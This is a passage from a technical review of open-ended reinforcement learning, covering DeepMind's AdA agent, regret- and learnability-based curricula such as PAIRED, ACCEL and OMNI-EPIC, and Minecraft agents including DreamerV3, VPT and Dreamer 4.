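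Demonstrations helped AdA on some tasks but not others. An expert controlled AdA's body during the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. In one task, AdA tended to go to a black cube when the goal was a yellow one, a habit it had apparently acquired in training. After one human demonstration, it went to the yellow cube. But watching a person succeed at "Spacer Tool" didn't help, nor did a demonstration of "Transform to Transport", in which the player has to turn a fragile object into a sturdy one, carry it, and change it back.

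These failures fit the theoretical prediction that a meta-trained agent will struggle to learn a kind of solution that its training almost never rewarded.

### Bigger networks, longer memories and more tasks

Bauer and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 265 million transformer parameters for the same number of steps. Larger networks scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of trials, so size helped adaptation more than first attempts. Size also helped most on an agent's weaker tasks, as measured by its 20th-percentile score. The trend was roughly a straight line on suitably scaled axes, as it is for language models, but it covered a much smaller range of sizes.

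Larger networks also need more computation per step. With 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the smallest network can train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. The best size for that amount of computation was about 57 million transformer parameters. Some of the extra computation may have come from inefficient code for choosing actions. When the researchers counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks still did better, though by less.

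Longer memory also helped, even on a limited budget. Scores after five trials kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, although five trials take at most 1,500 steps. Apparently the network works better when it can read directly from stored moments than when it must rely on information passed up through its layers.

AdA stopped improving after about 13 trials when it was trained with at most six. Training it with up to 24 trials and a longer memory let it keep improving over sessions of more than half an hour. Extending the memory alone didn't help, because the agent hadn't been trained to use the extra memory.

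One experiment compared agents trained on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks, made by combining 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, and the larger had 25 billion, made from 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on the test tasks, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks.

The agents did not run out of tasks in either pool. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps, and the program ran every task it accepted 30 times, with at least 75 steps each time. An agent could therefore have trained on at most about 11 million tasks, a small fraction of even the smaller pool. But it would have met each landscape and each game many times in different combinations, so the larger pool probably helped by providing a greater variety of landscapes and games.

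The other experiment replaced the 4,000 landscapes with a single empty room with 5,000 different starting arrangements of objects. Both pools had the same number of games, so they were similar in size. In the empty room, performance began to fall once networks exceeded 42 million transformer parameters, but with many landscapes performance kept rising up to 75 million, the largest size in that experiment.

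This suggests that simple tasks limit what a larger network can gain, no matter how many tasks there are. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the decline in the empty room rests on results from a single larger network, and the two groups of agents had different teachers. The empty-room teacher came from more than six generations of distillation that began in the original XLand. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the tasks.

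### Open versions and learning from records

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls what AdA does in-context reinforcement learning. Few researchers could study this at AdA's scale, because DeepMind never released XLand and training AdA took five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised chips.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open alternative to AdA's environment. It has similar hidden rules and dead ends, but its world is a flat grid, which lets it run at millions of steps per second. The researchers trained a simple recurrent agent on it by the same general method as AdA's. On the most varied set of tasks, the agent was still far from the best possible score after a trillion steps, ten times as many as in AdA's main training run. When they left some types of goal out of training, the agent scored much lower on those goals than on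 familiar ones, even in the simplest set of tasks.

This result is consistent with AdA's, because the simple agent lacked the attention, task selection and teacher that AdA needed, and a plain recurrent network had also failed in DeepMind's experiments. But the result does show that a huge amount of varied experience isn't enough by itself.

Another approach avoids meta-reinforcement learning by imitating other agents as they learn. In Algorithm Distillation, researchers record ordinary agents from their first attempts until they succeed, then train a transformer to predict the next action in these records. To predict well, the transformer has to reproduce the agents' improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer instead learns to predict the best action from an unordered sample of experience in the same task. Both methods work without human data but need other agents to solve the training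 tasks first.

In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) tested Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on records of agents in nearly 30,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, which took 50,000 GPU-hours to collect. On unseen tasks, Algorithm Distillation raised its average return from about 0.28 to 0.4 over up to 500 episodes. The recorded agents had reached about 0.9 on their own tasks. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer didn't learn to adapt even on the simplest tasks, probably because the agent sees only part of the grid at a time.

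The same method did better when the tasks were mostly about control. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a modified version on 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, robot manipulation and heating buildings. They tested it on 46 unseen tasks from the same domains. With examples of expert behaviour in its memory, it reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's score in four of the domains. In eight of the ten, it did about as well without the examples, but Polubarov and colleagues still judge its ability to explore as limited.

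*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) extends this kind of training to thousands of environments. It also relies on a strong reference policy for each task, so someone has to train an expert before the general agent can learn from it.

### New bodies, new tasks and new environments

Other researchers kept AdA's basic method, in which the agent learns from its own attempts and remembers earlier ones. Polubarov and colleagues place AMAGO in this family. The clearest success so far is in robotics. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one walking controller on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The controller doesn't receive a description of its body, so it has to infer it from the effects of its movements.

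They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that weren't in its training. A score of 1 means that the robot got all the way to its target:

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Same training, plain recurrent memory | 0.37 |
| Transformer with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 |
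| Specialist trained on the robot itself | 0.99 |

Practice helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, raising its score from 0.87 to 0.96. The controller also worked on real robots without further training. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it kept walking on the other three legs, although the controller had not been trained on such damage. This is good evidence that adaptation learned in simulation can work in the physical world. However, the generated robots followed common design principles, and the task was always to move.

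Progress on new kinds of task has been slower. Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and several researchers had argued that an agent can't realistically adapt to unfamiliar families of its tasks without extra information. *METTA* (2026) suggests that this was too pessimistic. Its meta-trained agent, which has a long memory, had a success rate on unseen families up to about 40 percentage points higher than that of other methods, though the arm and its controls were still the same.

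No agent trained from scratch in this line of work has adapted to a completely different environment. One practical obstacle is that meta-learning usually assumes that observations have the same format in every task, as Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) explain in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. AdA's network requires an image of a certain size and a coded list of XLand rules. LocoFormer handles different robots by using one list of joints large enough for most of them. Vintix II has separate input and output networks for different groups of tasks, so it can't be used in an entirely new domain.

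Text can describe almost any environment, so it offers a common format. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a language model that practised tasks over repeated episodes, much as AdA did. The model then learned in unseen environments about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This extends AdA's way of learning beyond a single simulator, but the model had already learned from human text.

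## Where an endless supply of useful tasks could come from

The XLand agent and AdA both depended on a program that selected their training tasks, because most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. Some of the rest differ from earlier tasks only in ways that don't matter. More tasks become trivial as the agent learns, so open-ended training can continue only while something keeps finding tasks at the edge of what the agent can do.

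### Why the hardest tasks are a bad choice

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies a simulator but leaves some settings open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. An algorithm then chooses those settings to suit the agent's current policy.

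The simplest algorithm chooses the environment's settings at random, which is called domain randomisation. Randomly scattered blocks almost never line up into corridors, so the agent rarely encounters anything like a maze. Minimax training instead searches for the settings that give the agent the lowest return. But a maze whose goal is walled off gives the lowest possible return, and the agent can't learn anything from it.

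Dennis and colleagues proposed looking for high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets:

regret(π, θ) = U_θ(π\*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here θ stands for the settings of one task, U_θ(π) is the return of policy π on that task, and π\*_θ is the best possible policy for it. Suppose an agent gets more reward for reaching the goal sooner, and so far can only walk in straight lines:

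| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One wall to walk around | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Long, winding maze | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax training treats the winding maze and the sealed one alike, because the agent scores zero on both. Once the agent starts to solve the winding maze, it scores zero only on the sealed one. Training on regret excludes the sealed maze immediately, because no agent could do better there. It also favours the single wall over the winding maze at first, since the best possible return is higher on easier tasks. Once the agent learns to walk around the wall, the regret there falls and the winding maze becomes the best choice.

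The agent's aim, in turn, is to make its worst regret as small as possible:

π_MR = argmin over π of ( max over θ of [U_θ(π\*_θ) − U_θ(π)] )

This is the minimax-regret objective. Dennis and colleagues proved that if some policy succeeds at every solvable task, and the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated, then a minimax-regret policy will also succeed at all those tasks. The guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the task-setting algorithm could do better by changing its strategy. Training may never reach one. The guarantee also covers only the tasks that the open settings can describe.

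### Mutating, building, replaying and editing

An earlier system had managed without regret. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then builds up a population of courses, each with its own agent. It repeats three operations:

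1. It makes small random changes to courses whose agents score at least 200, for example by widening the gaps. It keeps a new course only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, and gives priority to the most unusual ones.
2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tries agents on one another's courses, and replaces a course's agent if another one does better there.

To test whether this roundabout process was necessary, Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on them with the same learning algorithm. A course counted as solved at a score of 230, but the new agents' best scores over five attempts were 18, 40 and 14. Agents lost 100 points for falling over, so these had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still. POET's agents got across because they had practised on other courses first. This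 is good evidence for Clune's view that the steps to an ambitious goal often don't look like progress towards it.

But people picked the limits of 50 and 300 for this particular game, and each agent specialises in one course. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

Dennis and colleagues' own method, PAIRED, uses regret to set the difficulty automatically. Nobody knows the best policy for each maze, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return in place of the best policy's. A third network, the builder, creates each maze by placing the starting point, the goal and the obstacles one at a time. Both agents then try the maze several times, and PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average. The builder and the antagonist earn more reward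 when this difference is large, and the main agent earns more when it is small. The builder earns nothing for a maze whose goal can't be reached, because both agents fail.

On an unfamiliar maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for minimax training and none for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two methods' agents in none. However, PAIRED cannot distinguish a solvable maze that defeats both agents from an impossible one. The builder is also hard to train because it too learns from rare rewards.

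Prioritised level replay, the method that AdA used, needs no builder. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, generated levels at random and had the agent return to the most useful ones. They scored each level by how badly the agent's network had predicted the agent's returns there. The error is small both on levels the agent has no chance of solving and on levels it has mastered, because the network correctly predicts failure or success. The error is largest on levels where the agent has begun to succeed but can't yet do so reliably.

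The probability of replaying a level combines its score with its staleness, which is the time since the agent last played it:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_staleness

Suppose three levels rank first, second and third by score. Jiang and colleagues weight levels by 1/rank, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which give probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. If the agent last played the top two 10 episodes ago and the third 80 episodes ago, their staleness probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. With a weight of ρ = 0.1 on staleness, the final probabilities are 50%, 26% and 24%. The third level gets extra practice because its score is out of date and the agent may have forgotten how to play it.

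This improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. The original method had no theoretical guarantee, but *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) showed how to modify it to get one like PAIRED's. In the modified version, the agent learns from a new level only after the algorithm has scored it and kept it.

Random generation is still a poor way to find complicated levels. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues therefore combined replay with POET's mutations in a method called ACCEL (*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, 2022). ACCEL starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms, and trains the agent on those with high estimated regret. It then makes a few small edits to each, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the edited levels that also have high estimated regret. This assumes that small edits usually change regret only a little.

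ACCEL's mazes became more complex even though no rule required it. On mazes far larger than those in training, its agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for prioritised level replay. On the walker's courses, a single ACCEL agent did well across several kinds of obstacle with less than half a percent of the experience POET used. But it succeeded only 12% of the time on very hard courses from the same generator, and it rarely solved POET's own hardest courses. POET's agents, which each specialise in one course, may be able to handle harder courses than a generalist can.

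### What the regret estimates measure

All the regret-based methods rely on estimates of regret, because calculating true regret would require the best policy for every level, which is what training is supposed to find. Researchers had mostly assumed that the estimates were close enough.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common ways of scoring levels. Positive value loss averages how far the agent's results exceeded its network's predictions. MaxMC is the agent's highest return so far on a level minus the return its network predicts. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved, and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate on it.

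MaxMC had no correlation with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and rose slightly with the agent's success rate. Positive value loss did a little better but was so noisy that it often picked levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the network predicts returns poorly when the agent can see only part of the world. If an agent reliably earns 0.9 on a level but its network predicts 0.5, MaxMC estimates a regret of 0.4, even though the true regret may be zero. If the agent has never solved a difficult level, its highest return is zero, so MaxMC estimates no regret and may miss a lot of it.

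Learnability is a simpler score for levels that the agent either solves or doesn't. If p is the agent's success rate on a level, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). The first factor is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve.

| Success rate p | Room to improve 1 − p | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
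| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0196 |

A level that the agent solves half the time scores about 13 times as high as either of the others. XLand's sample thresholds would have rejected a maze that the agent solved six times out of ten, even though the maze's learnability is 0.24, close to the maximum.

The resulting method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, trains it for a while on a mixture of the most learnable ones and new random ones, then repeats the process. It beat prioritised level replay and domain randomisation in all four settings Rutherford and colleagues tried, including XLand-MiniGrid. Its advantage was mostly in reliability. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained with the new one did better on their worst levels.

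Rutherford and colleagues also tried an ideal version of regret, which scored levels by the agent's failure rate and used only levels they knew to be solvable. It did about as well as learnability, so the idea behind regret seems sound. The same score did badly when they included impossible levels, because the agent always fails those and they therefore score highest.

Learnability also has problems. Levels with success rates of 0.02 and 0.98 get the same score, even though the harder one may lead to a new skill while the easier one only refines a skill the agent already has. An agent with a 2% chance of success will also fail ten times in a row about 82% of the time, so a short trial will usually make the level look impossible. And if a coin toss decides whether the agent succeeds, its success rate stays at 0.5, so the level gets the highest possible learnability score even though the agent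 can learn nothing from it. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to levels without randomness.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses prioritised level replay's combination of score and staleness.

### A test on tens of millions of physics puzzles

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tried these methods on a much broader range of tasks than mazes and obstacle courses, which each vary a single kind of task. Its simulator builds two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every scene, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting it touch a red one. These few parts can represent a walking robot, a pinball table, a lunar lander or a machine that grasps objects.

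Matthews and colleagues used a program to generate tens of millions of scenes and discard those that were solved even when the agent did nothing. Many of the remaining scenes were impossible to solve. In preliminary experiments, prioritised level replay and ACCEL did no better than random selection, so the researchers chose scenes by learnability instead. They trained agents from scratch for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-designed scenes.

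The agent trained on small scenes solved most of the small test scenes on the first attempt. Results were worse on medium scenes, and on large ones they improved slowly and unevenly. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a larger share of random scenes are impossible as scenes get more complex, which leaves the agent with less to learn from. The agent had also learned something general about movement. When given an unfamiliar body and an unreachable target overhead, it tended to move the body under the target. It did this very well with a car, less well with a snake, and less reliably with randomly assembled bodies.

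When fine-tuned on the large scenes, the general agent learned most of them faster than a new agent trained from scratch. It couldn't solve two difficult walking and hopping scenes at first but became competent at them, while agents trained only on those scenes never became reliable. On at least one scene, which had thrusters and large obstacles, the general agent learned more slowly than a new one.

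In a scene called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to get a run-up before jumping a gap. Reversing lowers its reward at first, and an agent trained only on this scene never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent had never seen the scene but succeeded about 5% of the time, and reliably after a little fine-tuning. Its practice on other scenes made the first success likely enough to learn from, as human data does in the exploration argument. Matthews and colleagues caution that this happened in only 2 of the 74 scenes.

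As with XLand, the training generator could in principle have produced all the test scenes, so the results show competence across one task space. That space is varied, though, and the results also suggest that methods developed on mazes may not carry over to richer worlds.

### New, learnable and pointless

A task can be solvable, new and suitably difficult and still be a waste of time. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly different patterns. Each pattern is new and learnable, so a curriculum based on difficulty could keep setting such tasks indefinitely.

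A common way to choose tasks is by learning progress, measured by comparing the agent's recent success rate with a slower-moving average. This excludes tasks like predicting a coin toss, where success doesn't improve with practice, but it doesn't exclude tasks that are learnable but trivial. Researchers have tried to write formulas for novelty or interest, but agents tend to satisfy them by producing many trivial variations.

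OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on human writing should have absorbed some of this judgement, because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. They tell the model which tasks the agent already does well and ask which others would be worth learning. Tasks that the model labels boring keep only a thousandth of their weight in the curriculum.

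In one test, Zhang and colleagues used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They took 15 of the game's own tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on each of the original and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, a curriculum based on progress would spend 86% of its time on the boring tasks. OMNI's weighting would reduce this to 0.6% if the language model judged every task correctly.

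OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were obvious repetitions. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise a distinction people have already drawn, which is easier than judging which tasks will be useful to an agent much later.

### Environments written in code

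OMNI still chose tasks from a fixed kind of world. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models both invent the tasks and write the environments. Clune was a senior researcher on both projects, which take up his proposal for AI-generating algorithms.

A language model reads descriptions of some tasks that agents have learned and some they have failed to learn, then proposes a new one. A language model also writes the task's program, including the objects, the reward and a test for success. The system then compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent trains on the remaining tasks, usually starting each one from the policy for the most similar task already solved. If the agent fails, the system revises the program a limited number of times before recording the task as a failure.

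In one run, agents controlling a simple wheeled robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it. After another agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later platform tasks. Over the whole run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6.

A longer run produced 200 varied tasks, including ball games, deliveries and rescues across moving platforms, but Faldor and colleagues trained no agents on them and instead assumed that every task could be learned. The programs that test for success are also unreliable, since their results matched human judgments only about 73% of the time. Each agent they did train was a specialist, so the experiment doesn't show whether this variety produces a more general agent.

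In principle, a program can describe any environment a computer can simulate, a far wider range than XLand's landscapes or Kinetix's shapes. But the programs in these experiments all used one existing physics simulator, so the tasks were limited to what it could represent.

By November 2026, coding agents could write whole games. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent descriptions of skills such as dodging or aiming at moving targets. For each skill, the agent wrote a game, instructions for the player, a test for success and a scripted teacher that could play the game. The teacher could read hidden information, such as the exact positions of enemies, but had to act through an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

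The system checked for impossible and trivial games. In preliminary tests, the teacher had to succeed at least 95% of the time, while players that stood still, held down the forward key or pressed keys at random had to fail almost every time. A teacher following the wrong instruction also had to fail, so that a player couldn't succeed by shooting the red targets when told to shoot the blue ones. The system repaired or discarded games that failed these checks.

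Liu and colleagues then trained an agent called Script2Play to imitate about 150 hours of the teachers' play, 123 of them in 41 generated games and the rest in Minecraft. They tested it on five Unreal Engine 5 games that it hadn't trained on. It averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for the best agent trained on human play, which had learned from 1,600 hours of recordings. This is strong evidence that generated games can replace recordings of people playing.

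The choice of skills mattered a great deal, and more variety did not always help. In a separate experiment, agents trained without any combat games scored zero on a shooting game. Those trained only on combat games scored 0.72, and adding games about running and jumping raised this to 0.99. But the running and jumping games made agents worse at a survival game, because the agents kept moving forward and fell.

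Script2Play isn't an example of open-ended reinforcement learning, however. Its agent learned by behaviour cloning, and people chose the mix of skills by surveying popular games and benchmarks. The generator didn't adapt to what the agent could do. The scripted teacher also limits the method to tasks that a program can already solve with access to hidden information.

### Worlds generated by a neural network

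A world model can serve as a simulator without anyone writing its rules. Google DeepMind's Genie models learn from video to predict how a scene will change when someone acts in it. Genie 3, released in 2025, generates an interactive 3D world from a written description, and the agent SIMA 2 has practised in such worlds. A network trained on enough video of fires could show wood burning, which XLand's simulator can't.

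Matthews and colleagues point out that if agents could train entirely inside such models, only computation would limit how much experience they get. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) combines this idea with the earlier curriculum methods, using prioritised level replay to choose what the agent practises.

But a world model makes mistakes, and an agent that trains to maximise reward may learn to exploit them. It also generates video without recording where everything is, so something has to judge from the image whether a player is near a sphere, which XLand could check exactly. Difficulty is a problem too, because a written description such as "a cave with a hidden exit" doesn't guarantee that the exit exists.

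### Whether human data has come back in

Language models and world models have learned from what people wrote and filmed, so in one sense these systems rely on human data again. They may also face the limit that Silver and Sutton warned about. If a language model decides which tasks are worth learning, an agent may never practise tasks that people wrongly consider dull, such as rearranging silverware, which could be good training for a robot hand.

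The other answer is that human data shapes what the agent practises but not how it acts. OMNI-EPIC's agents start with random weights or with weights from earlier agents in the archive. They learn from images, joint positions and rewards, without demonstrations of how to do tasks such as crossing a bridge. They therefore count as trained from scratch, as do XLand's agents, even though humans designed their goals. Script2Play doesn't, because it began as a pretrained vision-language model.

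OMNI-EPIC is compatible with the claim that an agent can learn to act without copying people. It can't support the stronger claim that a whole system could keep inventing useful challenges without human knowledge, because its challenges are invented by a language model trained on human writing.

Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that their system reproduces environments from its training data, though they searched online and found no matches. They argue that even familiar environments would be useful, and that a growing archive of discoveries might lead the language model well beyond what people have written. Testing the second claim would take a run long enough that most tasks in the archive were ones no person had thought of, and the agents would have to learn them.

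## Minecraft with and without human data

The agents described so far learned in different worlds, so their results don't show how much difference human data makes. Minecraft, a building and survival game in which the player digs up and places one-metre blocks in a randomly generated world, allows a closer comparison. Researchers have tried to get agents to obtain a diamond there with no human data, with recordings of people playing, and with language models trained on text about the game. But the agents seldom had the same controls, which can determine whether an agent learns anything.

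### From a log to a diamond

The player starts with nothing. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and mining one takes at least an iron pickaxe. The usual route goes through 12 items:

log → planks → sticks → crafting table → wooden pickaxe → cobblestone → stone pickaxe → iron ore → furnace → iron ingot → iron pickaxe → diamond

Most steps require items from earlier ones, often several. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots and two sticks. Smelting the ingots requires a furnace, which takes eight pieces of cobblestone. Experienced players need about 20 minutes for the whole chain, or 24,000 actions at the game's rate of 20 per second. Lava or a monster can end the attempt at any point.

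A Minecraft player that acts at random will almost never collect a log. With the ordinary controls, even a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. Baker and colleagues, who built the video-trained agent VPT, put a random player's chance of doing this at 1 in 2⁶⁰. A player that presses the button at random on half of its steps would need about 3.7 billion years of play on average to get one log. This extreme exploration problem comes more from the controls than from the difficulty of the task itself.

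### DreamerV3: practice in imagination

DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. It learns a world model from its own play and then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*).

At each step, an encoder compresses the agent's observation into a short code. The world model predicts the next code from its memory of earlier codes and actions, and also predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue. Another part of the network reconstructs the observation from the code, which forces the code to keep most of what was on the screen. Training reduces three errors together:

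L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred measures errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and the end of the episode. L_dyn pulls the model's prediction towards the code the encoder produces from the next observation, and L_rep pulls the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every scene the same code. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues give L_rep a small weight and ignore L_dyn and L_rep once they are small enough.

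The policy then practises without touching the game. It starts from a stored moment of real play and picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two continue like this for 16 steps, which is less than a second of play. A further network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow. In simplified form, the return of an imagined sequence is:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ¹⁵r₁₅ + γ¹⁶v

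Here v is the critic's estimate for the last imagined situation and γ is 0.997. Suppose the sequence earns no reward but ends at a tree, where the critic's estimate is 0.5. The return is then about 0.48. If the critic's estimate at the start was only 0.3, the return is higher than estimated, so the policy becomes more likely to walk to the tree. The full method combines such estimates over shorter and longer stretches.

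DreamerV3's world model learns from every image, including the many that come with no reward. In tests on 14 tasks, the agent's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on learning to predict rewards. This is an advantage in Minecraft, where rewards are far apart.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents from different random starting points for 100 million steps each, about 1,400 hours of play, and every one of them found a diamond. A video on the project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* shows one agent finding its first after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. But by the end of training, the agents got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). Three other algorithms trained from scratch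 in the same environment never got one, although some made iron pickaxes.

### What made the game easier

DreamerV3 chose from 25 actions instead of using the ordinary controls. Some of these actions crafted an item in a single step, whereas a person has to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place. Along with a small image, the agent received exact counts of everything it was carrying and a record of the items it had already obtained in that episode.

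Blocks also broke within a few steps. Hafner and colleagues estimate that an agent choosing among 25 equally likely actions has about a 1 in 10⁵⁶⁰ chance of breaking a wood block at ordinary speed. They assume this takes 400 steps of holding the button, while Baker and colleagues assume 60. If a block breaks after three steps, the chance rises to about 1 in 16,000, and an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft interesting for AI research. That seems reasonable, but they also concede that nobody could discover the behaviour from scratch "without priors of how humans use computers".

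The rewards also helped DreamerV3 learn without human demonstrations, because the designers rewarded intermediate steps toward the diamond. The agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of the 12 items in an episode. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.997, a reward 50 seconds away is worth about 5% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing. DreamerV3 therefore chopped wood for the point it earned and the point for planks soon afterwards, while the eventual diamond gave it almost no incentive.

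### VPT: learning the controls from video

Baker and colleagues kept the ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, including dragging items in menus, and gave their agent only the image on the screen. They expected the agent to need a prior, and the obvious source was online video of people playing, but video doesn't record which keys the player pressed.

To recover the keys, they paid people to play while software recorded their actions, then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of recordings. This model uses the frames before and after an action to infer what the player did. If the view swings left, for example, the player moved the mouse left. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result. The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it was not trained on, and further experiments suggested that 100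 hours might have been enough.

Baker and colleagues used the model to label the 70,000 hours of video and trained a policy to copy the labelled actions using only past frames. The policy chopped down trees, swam and hunted animals, but it made a crafting table about once every five hours, while the paid players made more than five an hour.

They then trained agents by reinforcement learning in ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe:

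| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward, and no reliable way of collecting logs |
| Policy copied from the general video | Learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt iron |
| The same policy, trained further on videos of the start of the game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

This is the clearest evidence from Minecraft that human data can determine whether an agent learns. The middle row shows that a prior can fail in the same way as random play, only later. Baker and colleagues think the general policy was so unlikely to smelt iron that reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce.

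An agent can lose skills it learned from video before it needs them. A player has no use for a furnace until it has found iron, so training that rewards chopping wood can overwrite what the agent learned about furnaces. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised the agent for drifting from its original policy. Without the penalty, it never progressed beyond making crafting tables.

People given the same goal and the same ten minutes collected diamonds in 15% of episodes, slightly less often than the agent. But they made a diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes, so they usually made one once they had diamonds. The agent did so in about one in eight of the episodes where it collected diamonds.

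### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

VPT's final agent combined the video with about 194,000 hours of its own play. Robots can't practise on that scale without breaking things, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, asked whether an agent could learn to get diamonds from recordings alone. Their agent, Dreamer 4, used 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings, which VPT's developers had published. It saw the screen and used the keyboard and mouse, and it trained in three stages:

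1. A world model learned to predict the next frames of the recordings from earlier frames and the players' actions.
2. A policy learned to copy the players on 20 subtasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace. The network also learned to predict when a player had completed each one.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, which supplied both the frames and the rewards. A penalty kept the policy close to the players' behaviour.

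Mistakes in the world model are a greater risk here than for DreamerV3, which kept returning to the real game and could correct them. Hafner and colleagues tested the model by having people play inside it. The players completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a small wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the new model's context covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

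They then tested several agents in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of an hour each. All of these agents had learned from the same recordings and received the same instructions:

| Agent | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Copying players, from random weights | 0.6% | 0% |
| Copying players, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 11.2% | 0% |
| Copying players, starting from the world model | 16.9% | 0% |
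| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice added | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The diamonds came from only seven episodes, so the iron pickaxe results are firmer evidence. They suggest that learning to predict Minecraft video prepared an agent for the game better than general training on text and images did, and that imagined practice improved its performance considerably further.

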